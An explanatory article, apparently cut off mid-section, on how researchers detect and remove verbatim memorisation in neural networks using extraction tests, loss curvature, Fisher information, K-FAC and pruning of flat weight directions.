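# Finding memorised content in neural networks with loss curvature, weight factorisation and pruning

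## Memorisation, weights and loss curvature: the basic ideas

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of training examples. Some examples affect the weights so strongly that the trained network can repeat them. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, will produce a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when prompted with a short snippet of the book's opening. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report a 99.2% match, and most of the differences are formatting or American spellings in place of British ones. The procedure involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. The same procedure does not reproduce Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model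 instead writes plausible but different prose about the same hero.

The text of *Harry Potter* must be in the weights in some form. An engineer can point to the bits on a disk that hold a file, but Lemley and Cooper note that nobody, including the companies that build language models, can generally do the same for a model. Researchers therefore want to know which weights make the recitation possible, and whether they can be removed without harming everything else the model does. One recent attempt comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) keep the parts of a weight matrix to which the model's average error is most sensitive and set the rest to zero. Judging such a method requires a test for memorisation and a working idea of curvature.

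### Testing for memorisation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training sequence exactly when given its opening tokens. The usual test comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. It splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, then has the model continue the prefix by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. The passage is extractable if the output matches the suffix token for token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the model passes the test by continuing "My phone number is" with "555-6789". Merullo and colleagues test for verbatim memorisation with prefixes of 64 tokens and suffixes of 48.

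The length of the prefix greatly affects how much text a model recites. On a sample weighted towards often-repeated passages, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. But a longer prefix does not always extract more. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, so they controlled where each book excerpt sat in the window of text that the model processed at once. Prefixes from the very start of that window triggered the most recitation when they were short, especially in the smaller models. When the prefix began further in, recall fell sharply, and a longer prefix only partly restored it.

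Text before the prefix can also change the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed a retrieved document before each of 50,000 prefixes. Strongly memorised suffixes stayed probable, but borderline ones switched, more often from extractable to non-extractable than the reverse. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a passage has been deleted from the weights.

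Short suffixes create the opposite problem, because a good model can guess them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The study used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries that postdate it. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but also 1.84% of the unseen ones. With fifty-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data. Without a comparison to unseen text, getting a model to repeat a passage included in its prompt would count as a successful extraction.

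There is also the matter of how exact the match has to be. Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. In Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a passage from *The Great Gatsby* fails the standard test on Llama 1 13B because the greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. If one samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities instead, the model produces Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven. The probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of fifty correct tokens requires an average of about 0.87 per token. That is far from luck. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the share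 that counts as extractable varies fourfold with the rule:

| Rule | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, with a probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Merullo and colleagues report a strict score, which requires an exact match, and a loose one, which allows differences of up to a quarter of the suffix's length. With the strict score alone, a change to the model that altered only a comma in its output would appear to have erased the whole paragraph.

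### Known facts and wrong labels

A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France has stored a specific fact that it can recall under different wordings, whereas its recall of a memorised passage may depend on the exact wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) made this difference testable in *Hubble*, a suite of models for memorisation research. They inserted one of two paraphrases of the same statement, chosen at random, into the training data, so that researchers can check whether a model favours the wording it was trained on. Merullo and colleagues place factual recall somewhere between recitation and reasoning.

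Memorisation is easier to identify in image classifiers trained with label noise than in models trained on natural text. Label noise means random wrong labels that a researcher puts into a training set, such as the label "teapot" on a photograph of a dog. No general rule will predict that label, so a network can fit it only by memorising it. The experimenter therefore knows in advance which examples require memorisation and what their correct labels are, whereas neither is certain with natural text. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with 86 million parameters on the ImageNet photo collection with 10% of the labels randomised. These models reached 68.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 77.2% without the noise.

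Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave label memorisation a formal definition. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S without example i],

where h is the trained model. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training set.

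### Why networks memorise

Feldman argued that for many kinds of data, a model cannot avoid memorisation without losing accuracy, even though textbooks treat memorisation as harmful to generalisation. Real categories are mixtures of many subpopulations, a few of them common and a long tail of them rare. "Bird", for example, covers hundreds of species in various poses and lighting conditions. A training set of n examples will contain many subpopulations with exactly one member. Some of these singletons are outliers or errors, such as a dog labelled "teapot", and memorising them does not improve accuracy. Others represent subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the data distribution, and memorising one of those improves predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has, so the best policy is to memorise both.

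Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) looked for the effect in real networks by training thousands of models on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but if memorised examples were mostly junk, removing them should have hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. The paper also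 found 1,298 test images whose prediction depended heavily on a single training image, which is closer to what the theory requires.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to whole examples. Its tasks include a simplified version of next-token prediction. In these tasks, every learner close to the best possible accuracy must encode nearly everything about a large subset of its training examples, including irrelevant details. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues concede is a significant simplification for language.

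The long-tail argument also applies less well to recited text than to rare birds. It concerns examples that a model sees once, but Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely recite strings that occur only a few times in the training data and recite heavily duplicated ones far more often. Wei and colleagues add that frequency matters relative to the size of the corpus. A model memorises a password that appears once in a small corpus better than the same password in a large one. The long-tail argument therefore gives a reason why training should leave any room for memorisation, but repetition does more to explain which passages a model memorises.

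### Why anyone wants to find the content

Some of the reasons for finding memorised content are legal. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and erasing a phone number from a model's weights requires some way to find it, or at least suppress it. In copyright law, the question is whether the model itself is a copy. Lemley and Cooper describe two recent rulings that differ on this. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect how a model encodes a work to matter a great deal.

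There are also scientific reasons to look for memorised content. A benchmark stops measuring ability once its answers are in the training data, so it would be useful to distinguish answers the model remembered from those it worked out. People also disagree about how much of what language models do is reassembled training text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer for the method of Merullo and colleagues, quotes a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that removing some of a model's knowledge while keeping a "cognitive core" might improve it. This would work only if that knowledge can be separated from the core in the weights, which is an empirical question.

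### Weight matrices

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, called the MLP layer, which processes each position separately. At each position the network holds a list of numbers called activations. An MLP weight matrix W maps a list x to a new list Wx, and each number in Wx is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. If W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), the input (1, 2) becomes (2, 7).

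In the OLMo 2 models that Merullo and colleagues edit, each MLP layer has three weight matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. The gate and up projections each turn the incoming list of numbers into a longer one. The layer passes the gate projection's output through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the up projection's output. The down projection then returns the list to its original length. In a 7-billion-parameter model, each of these matrices holds tens of millions of weights. Pruning means setting chosen parts of a network to zero, whether single weights, whole units or components of a matrix.

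### Loss as a surface

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text. It is roughly the number of next tokens that are plausible at each step according to the model, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity after an edit is a quick way to check for unintended damage to the model. Before any edit, OLMo 2 7B has a perplexity of 19.04 on the mixed text that Merullo and colleagues use for this check.

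For a fixed text, the loss depends only on the weights, so it forms a surface over the space of possible weight settings. Training ends somewhere near the bottom of a basin in this surface. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the surface changes as the weights move in some direction.

Two weights are enough to see how it works. Let x and y be the distances that the weights have moved from their trained values, and suppose that

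L = 50x² + 0.5y².

The slope is 100x along x and y along y, so the curvatures are 100 and 1. A step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along x but by only 0.005 along y. The basin is therefore a narrow valley, steep in the x direction and nearly flat in the y direction.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Here its rows are (100, 0) and (0, 1). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a Hessian, each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector.

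This may seem like a lot of apparatus for reading off two numbers. It earns its keep when the valley does not line up with the individual weights. Take

L = 25(x + y)² + 0.25(x − y)².

Its Hessian has rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). Each weight has a curvature of 50.5, so anyone who tests them one at a time will conclude that they matter equally and that neither can be changed safely. But raising both by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the loss, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the eigenvalues are again 100 and 1, so this is the same valley turned by 45 degrees. A combined change like (1, −1) is called a weight direction, and a weight direction with low curvature is called a flat direction.

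Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λc². Deleting the weights' component along that eigenvector moves them a distance c equal to the component's size. Deleting a component along a flat direction therefore raises the loss only slightly, unless the component is large. The formula is a local approximation and becomes less reliable as c grows.

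A real model's Hessian is too large to write down. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation. They must also choose which text to compute the loss on, because the curvature depends on the text. Along the same weight direction, the curvature of the loss on one memorised paragraph can differ from the curvature of the loss averaged over millions of tokens.

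## Why memorised content is sharp for one example and flat on average

A network that has memorised a mislabelled photograph gives the expected answer for that photograph and little else. A small disturbance to the photograph or to the weights can be enough to lose the answer, so the loss on that example tends to be sharply curved. Merullo and colleagues look for memorised content in directions of the weights where the loss is flat, but they mean the loss averaged over a dataset, so the two claims are compatible. The claim about single examples has more direct evidence, and the claim about averages follows from it only with some extra assumptions.

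### Curvature around a single image

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used this sharpness to score each training image. They hold the weights fixed and vary the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the Hessian H of the loss with respect to those numbers is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix. The score is the trace of H², which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Because the eigenvalues are squared, strong curvature raises the score whether the loss bends up or down.

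Garg and colleagues estimate the trace of H² without computing H itself. They draw a random vector v in which each entry is +1 or −1, shift the image by a small step h along v, and compare the slope of the loss before and after. The difference in slope, divided by h, approximates Hv, and the average of ‖Hv‖² over many random v equals the trace of H². They repeat the measurement throughout training, usually once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), and average the results.

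One check compared curvature scores from a single training run with Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out memorisation scores, which had taken thousands of runs. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.72 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any lists of positive numbers, and two lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. However, an older curvature score, measured in one direction at the end of training, reached only 0.17 on CIFAR-100, so the agreement is not automatic.

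Mislabelled images make a more convincing test. Garg and colleagues randomly changed between 1% and 10% of the labels, trained a network until it fitted them, and ranked the images by curvature. For handwritten digits, a random mislabelled image ranked above a random correctly labelled one at least 99.9% of the time. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, this fell from 97.4% with 1% of labels wrong to 92.9% with 10% wrong. For CIFAR-100 it was lower, at 90.9% to 84.3%. A rival score, which measures how soon a network forgets an example once training continues without it, did better on CIFAR-100.

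The ranking also revealed label errors that were already in the dataset. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, such as the same chair labelled both "folding chair" and "rocking chair". Feldman and Zhang's scores had not flagged these pairs. High curvature therefore also picks out examples that are hard to fit for reasons other than rarity, such as conflicting labels.

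### Privacy and the curvature bound

In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) looked for a theoretical reason why curvature and memorisation should be related. They connected both to differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This limits memorisation under Feldman's definition, because mem(A, S, i) can be at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is about 0.095 for ε = 0.1.

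Their main theorem bounds memorisation by curvature. With high probability,

|mem(A, S, i)| ≤ (1/L) · E[Curv(zᵢ, S without i)] + c₁,

where zᵢ is the i-th example, L is the largest possible loss, and Curv is the trace of the Hessian with respect to the input. The proof compares zᵢ with a similar example in the training set and expands the loss around it. The slope terms average out, which leaves the curvature and a correction that depends on how far apart the two examples are.

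This is an upper bound, so low curvature limits memorisation, but high curvature doesn't imply it. The theorem also uses the curvature of a model trained without example i, whereas Garg and colleagues measured curvature in a network trained with it. The theorem therefore makes their score plausible but doesn't quite prove that it works.

Another problem is the size of c₁, which includes terms for how stable the training algorithm is, how well it generalises and how biased the model is, each multiplied by roughly the number of training examples, m. Since mem never exceeds 1, the bound gives no information once c₁ reaches 1. With 50,000 examples, a stability constant of L/50,000 is enough to make c₁ that large.

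A companion theorem shows that privacy limits the average curvature:

E[Curv] ≤ L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) + c₂.

For 50,000 examples and ε = 1, the first term alone is about 31,600 times L. To judge how tight the bounds are, Ravikumar and colleagues run experiments, and they report that memorisation scores rise roughly linearly with curvature on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These results are better evidence for the link between curvature and memorisation than the constants in the theorems.

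### Does it matter that the curvature is in the input?

Both groups measure curvature with respect to the pixels, while the curvature edit works on weights. Merullo and colleagues say in a footnote that this difference doesn't matter for the claim that memorised examples are sharp. For a single example this is mostly right, at least in a simple first layer that computes Wx from the image x. Shifting the image by δ changes the layer's output by Wδ, and so does adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights while keeping the image fixed. So if a small shift of the image makes the loss spike, some change to the first layer's weights does too.

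This distinction matters when the aim is to delete memorised content. Input curvature ranks examples, but a pixel direction can't be removed from the network. Weights are shared by all examples, and two memorised photographs might depend on the same weight direction or on two unrelated ones. The averaging argument depends on which is true, but the photographs' input curvatures would look the same in either case. Language adds a further complication because tokens are discrete, so a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

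### Tests on diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (October 2026), Sule, Yu and colleagues tested whether input curvature reveals when such a model starts to copy its training images. They trained models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on sets of 128 or 10,240 celebrity faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. After 150,000 training steps, 99.8% of the images from the model trained on 128 ImageNet pictures were copies. The model trained on 4,096 never copied steadily.

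Average curvature over the training images rose with the share of copies. On the face images, it began to rise before any copying started, so the rise did not mark the onset. A better signal was the gap between curvature on training images and on held-out images, which opened as copying began to increase rapidly. The loss on held-out ImageNet images kept falling and gave no warning. Waiting for the gap to peak would still detect copying late, because most of the ImageNet models were already copying by then.

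The result was worse for single images. Once the model reproduced all of its training faces, a face's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. But at a given point in training, the images that a model had copied generally had higher average curvature than the ones it had not.

This does not contradict Garg and colleagues, who studied the effect of leaving an image out of training, not how often it is copied. Sule and colleagues also define a leave-one-out score for diffusion models. They bound it using the curvature at the image in a model trained without it and the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set. To test this, they removed the ten most-copied images and retrained. The new model's curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models until very late in training. The bound relies on many assumptions, and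 the experiments cover only two datasets.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measures the curvature of the log-probability that a model assigns to a generated image, one coordinate at a time, to find which part of the image is a copy. High curvature at a coordinate means that the model allows little variation there. This happens in copied regions, but also in a plain black background that the user asked for. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of a baseline that fits the data less closely, such as the same model run without a prompt.

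On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the subtraction raised the share of memorised prompts that curvature caught from 8.2% to 98.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For partly copied images, Kim and Lee scored each predicted region by dividing the area it shares with the true region by the total area the two regions cover. Raw curvature scored 0.586, only slightly better than the 0.560 from marking the whole image as copied, while curvature after the subtraction scored 0.899. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, report that the curvature of memorised images also rises sharply in the last denoising steps and stays in the same places from one step to the next.

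Kim and Lee's result suggests that high curvature should not be equated with memorisation. In *On the Geometry of Memorization*, Bathula reaches a similar conclusion about networks' internal representations. Fitting rapidly varying labels produces large second-order variation whether the labels are structured or random, but with random labels the variation is concentrated in a few tall spikes.

### Averaging over a dataset

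Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples. Each example has a private weight direction, along which the loss on that example has curvature 500 and the loss on every other example has curvature 0. There is also one shared direction, along which the loss on every example has curvature 1. For any single example, its private direction is 500 times sharper than the shared one. Averaged over the whole dataset, each private direction has curvature 500/10,000 = 0.05, which is 20 times flatter than the shared direction's average of 1.

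Suppose the trained weights have a component of size 0.1 along each of these directions. By the ½λc² rule, deleting one private component adds 2.5 to the loss on its own example but only 0.00025 to the average loss. The increase of 2.5 would cut the probability of the memorised answer from 0.99 to about 0.08. Deleting the shared component adds 0.005 to the loss on every example, and therefore to the average. Someone who edits the weights by looking only at average loss will therefore delete the private component first.

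This is the reversal on which Merullo and colleagues base their edit. In their account, the sharp directions of individual examples point in different ways and "largely cancel in the average", while directions that many examples use add up. The part about adding up is right, but "cancel" is wrong for the quantity they compute. They use the Fisher information matrix,

F = average of g gᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label that one draws from the model's own predictions. Along a direction u of length 1, the curvature according to F is the average of (u·g)². Gradients can cancel: a value of +3 on one example and −3 on another average to 0. Their squares average to 9. No example can make a negative contribution to F, so averaging dilutes a private direction and never cancels it. (The full Hessian can have negative curvature, so some cancellation is possible there.)

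Because private directions are diluted rather than cancelled, the average along each one depends on how many examples use it, whereas with cancellation, adding more memorised examples might leave the average near zero. Twenty copies of the same passage in the dataset would raise the average along its private direction from 0.05 to 1, level with the shared one. Averaging therefore dilutes heavily duplicated passages least, and these are also the passages that models most readily reproduce verbatim.

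An opposite effect may offset this. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, an example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A memorised example whose answer the model is almost certain of may therefore add little Fisher curvature, unless the model's output is extremely sensitive to the weights. The 500 in the example is an assumption, and real values could be far lower.

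Dilution also leaves the total curvature unchanged. The 10,000 private directions have a combined average curvature of 500, against 1 for the shared direction. Deleting all of the private components would add 2.5 to the loss on every training example, so deleting many directions together can raise the loss substantially even when each one is flat on average. Deleting them would add nothing to the loss on new examples, which have no private directions in the network, so a test that used only new examples would miss the increase.

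### Exact Fisher matrices in small networks

The worked example assumes that memorised examples have separate directions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues tested that assumption in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (October 2026), starting from the same dilution argument.

They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 until it got every training label right. In one version they added 500 images of pure random noise, 1% of the training set, each with a random label. In another they gave 10% of the photographs a wrong label. They then computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, whereas Merullo and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC. Finally, they projected the layer's weights onto the k eigenvectors with the highest curvature, which set the weights' components in all other directions to zero.

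The noise images gave the clearest result. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on ordinary photographs, both training and test, but below 30% on the noise images, where guessing would give 10%. In the last layer, accuracy on noise and on photographs rose together as k increased, and the top 5% or so of directions held nearly all of the useful information. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network has merged the two kinds of image by that point. So even in this small network, flat directions contain memorised content in some layers and not in others.

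Mislabelled photographs have a correct label to recover, and the projection partly recovered it. Keeping only the top directions of the first layer raised accuracy on the true labels well above chance, although the network still predicted some of the wrong ones. In a later convolutional layer, the result depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. The top directions favoured the true labels when Bernstein and colleagues used only correctly labelled photographs, but the separation weakened when they included the mislabelled ones, and it broke down when they also projected all layers together.

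The simple dilution explanation does not predict this. In the worked example, leaving the memorised examples out of the average lowers their private directions from 0.05 to 0, but those directions rank below the shared direction either way. If including the memorised examples changes the ranking, their sharp directions probably overlap with one another or with those of ordinary photographs. The effect is also a practical problem for language models, because nobody has a complete list of the passages a model has memorised, whereas an experimenter who planted wrong labels can leave those examples out.

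### How private are the private directions?

Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many examples contribute to each eigenvector. If example i contributes curvature cᵢ along an eigenvector, the participation ratio over n examples is

Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²).

The ratio equals 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. In the first layer of the network with noise images, it fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs dominated the sharpest directions and noise images the flattest, as expected from the dilution argument. In the network with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across the whole spectrum. This is probably because a photograph of a dog labelled "teapot" still shows a dog, so the network processes it with many of the same features as other photographs of dogs.

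In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix of one image at a time, removed its sharpest directions from the weights, and checked what else changed. Memorised images lost their assigned labels more easily than ordinary photographs did, and mislabelled photographs reverted to their true label more often than they kept the false one. This is direct evidence from the weights that a memorised example depends on its own sharp directions.

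The side effects show how private those directions are. These are the accuracies after removing the top nine directions of a single image:

| Source of the nine directions | Accuracy measured on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noise image | All noise images | 100% | 75.6% |
| A noise image | Test photographs | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| A mislabelled photograph | All mislabelled photographs, wrong labels | 100% | 99.8% |
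| A mislabelled photograph | Test photographs | 73.4% | 72.4% |

Mislabelled photographs fit the worked example well, since deleting the sharp directions of one barely affects the others. Noise images do not fit it well, because the network also uses the sharp directions of one for many of the others. Memorised examples of the same kind can therefore share weights. If memorised licence notices or song lyrics did the same in a language model, averaging would dilute their directions less than the number of individual passages suggests.

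### Memorised tasks in a small transformer

Memorised content need not be a single example. Bernstein and colleagues also trained small three-block transformers on sequences of pairs (x, y), where y = w·x for a hidden list of five numbers w. To predict the last y, the model must work out w from the earlier pairs. When the training data contains only a few different w's, the model first learns to handle new ones, then gets worse at them because it memorises the ones in the training set.

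Projecting the MLP layer of the second block onto its top Fisher directions partly reversed this. The model did better on new w's, closing roughly half of the gap to the best point in training, and worse on the memorised ones. Doing the same to any other layer made the model worse on both.

The model's input never includes w, and many sequences share each w. Dilution should therefore depend much more on the number of different w's, which is small here, than on the number of sequences. The memorised tasks still ended up in flat directions, so rarity alone may not fully explain why memorised content is flat.

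### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues studied the mechanism in a linear model they could solve exactly. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features. The informative features are sᵢ = μᵢuᵢ, where each uᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and μᵢ sets the feature's size. The barcode z is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It is unrelated to the correct label yᵢ = aᵢuᵢ but different for every example. During training, the sign of yᵢ flips with probability ρᵢ.

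Ordinary least squares on n training examples gives the barcode features the weights

Θ_z = Ξ Π Zᵀ (Z Π Zᵀ)⁻¹.

Z holds the barcodes of the training examples, Ξ holds the random part of their label errors, and Π removes whatever the informative features can explain. With infinite data these weights would be zero, since barcodes and errors are unrelated. In a finite dataset they match by accident here and there, and least squares uses those accidents to fit wrong labels. The barcode weights contain nothing else, so deleting them after training always helps on average. The squared error on new, correctly labelled examples falls by

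ΔR = Tr(Σ) · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of 4aᵢ²ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), the total variance of the label noise.

With n = 1,000 examples, one informative feature with μ = 2 and a = 1, 200 barcode features, and 10% of labels flipped, the noise variance is 0.36. Deleting the barcode weights lowers the error by 0.36 × 200/798, or about 0.09. With 10,000 examples, the reduction would be only 0.007.

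The reversal follows from the same numbers. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature along the informative weight is 4 on every example. The curvature along the weight direction that matches one example's barcode is about 200 on that example and about 1 on a typical other example, because random barcodes overlap slightly. It averages about 1.2 over the dataset. The barcode direction is therefore about fifty times sharper than the informative one on its own example, but more than three times flatter on average.

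But the ranking depends on μ. If the informative feature had variance 1 instead of 4, the barcode direction would be sharper on average too. Bernstein and colleagues show that an informative feature blends into the barcodes when its variance falls below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.45 here. The eigenvectors are then mixtures, so deleting the flat ones removes useful information along with the noise. It is best to delete nothing when few labels are wrong, but when many are wrong, the error is lowest if an intermediate number of directions is deleted.

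The formula for ΔR also requires more examples than features, so the linear model cannot fit every wrong label exactly, whereas ResNet-20 did. The barcode model explains how flat directions can fill up with memorised noise, but it is less informative about a network that has memorised its whole training set.

Bernstein and colleagues are surprised that the projection works so well, even for the networks they tested. Fisher curvature describes the effect of small changes to the weights, but the projection makes a large change by zeroing most of a layer's directions. They suggest that these networks may have many directions along which even large changes barely affect the output, but they leave this for future work. They also ignore interactions between layers and warn that larger models may behave differently.

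### Other reasons for a direction to be flat

The evidence so far supports an inference from memorised to flat, with exceptions for some layers and for directions that many memorised examples share. The curvature edit needs the converse, that what is flat is mostly memorised. In the dataset of 10,000 examples, all of these directions are much flatter than the shared one:

| What the direction does | Examples that use it | Curvature on each of them | Average curvature |
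|---|---|---|---|
| Stores one memorised example | 1 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Applies a general rule that few examples need | 50 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 |

Deleting the unused direction is harmless but removes no memorised content. If the rarely used rule is deleted, the average loss barely rises even though a real ability is damaged. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon weight directions could hold precise and sophisticated structure, and say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend on such directions more than others.

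Participation ratios would help a little, since the direction for the single memorised example has a ratio of 0.0001 and the one for the rare rule has a ratio of 0.005, although their average curvatures are equal. But fifty copies of a memorised passage, each with curvature 10, would have the same average and ratio as the rule. Distinguishing the copies from the rule requires looking at what the fifty examples contain, or deleting the direction and testing whether the model fails on new problems that need the rule.

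## Splitting a weight matrix by curvature and deleting the flat part

Bernstein and colleagues could compute Fisher matrices exactly because ResNet-20 is a small network. In OLMo 2 7B, even one MLP matrix is too large for this. The gate projection, one of the model's 96 MLP matrices, maps 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so it has about 45 million weights. Its part of the Hessian has 45 million squared, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, entries, which would take up 8 petabytes at four bytes each.

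Merullo and colleagues get around this with K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature. Martens and Grosse developed it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to train networks in fewer steps. For the gate projection, K-FAC needs only two much smaller matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix describes the inputs, and an 11,008 by 11,008 matrix describes how the loss responds to the outputs. Together they have about 138 million entries and fit in less than a gigabyte. *CrispEdit* (2026), which uses K-FAC to edit language models, states that memory grows with d_in² + d_out² instead of d_in² × d_out², where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input and output lists.

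### Deriving K-FAC

A weight matrix W turns the input activations a into the outputs s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the i-th output. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount ε raises the i-th output by εaⱼ, which changes the loss by εgᵢaⱼ. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is therefore g aᵀ, the matrix whose (i, j) entry is gᵢaⱼ. If g = (3, −1) and a = (2, 1), its rows are (6, 3) and (−2, −1).

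The Fisher information matrix averages the products of pairs of gradient entries. For the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ, its entry is

average of (gᵢaⱼ)(gₖaₗ) = average of (gᵢgₖ)(aⱼaₗ).

The Kronecker product of two matrices, written ⊗, is the large matrix that contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. In this notation, the part of the Fisher matrix that belongs to W, called its block, is

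F = average of (ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ).

Up to this point nothing is approximate. K-FAC then averages the two factors separately:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ.

Martens and Grosse write A ⊗ G instead. The order depends only on whether one lists the weights of W column by column or row by row.

### What K-FAC assumes

Averaging the factors separately is correct if the products of gradients are statistically independent of the products of activations. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic conditions would make it exact. They show that the error would vanish if activations and gradients jointly followed a Gaussian distribution, but they know of no reason to expect that. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, the approximation still captured the coarse structure of the exact Fisher matrix.

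K-FAC can get these curvatures wrong. Suppose half of all tokens have activations along an input direction v₁ and gradients along an output direction u₁, while the other half have them along v₂ and u₂, all of size 1. No token combines v₁ with u₂ or v₂ with u₁, so a weight change that maps v₁ to u₂, or v₂ to u₁, has a curvature of 0. The other two combinations each have a curvature of ½, but K-FAC gives all four ½ × ½ = ¼.

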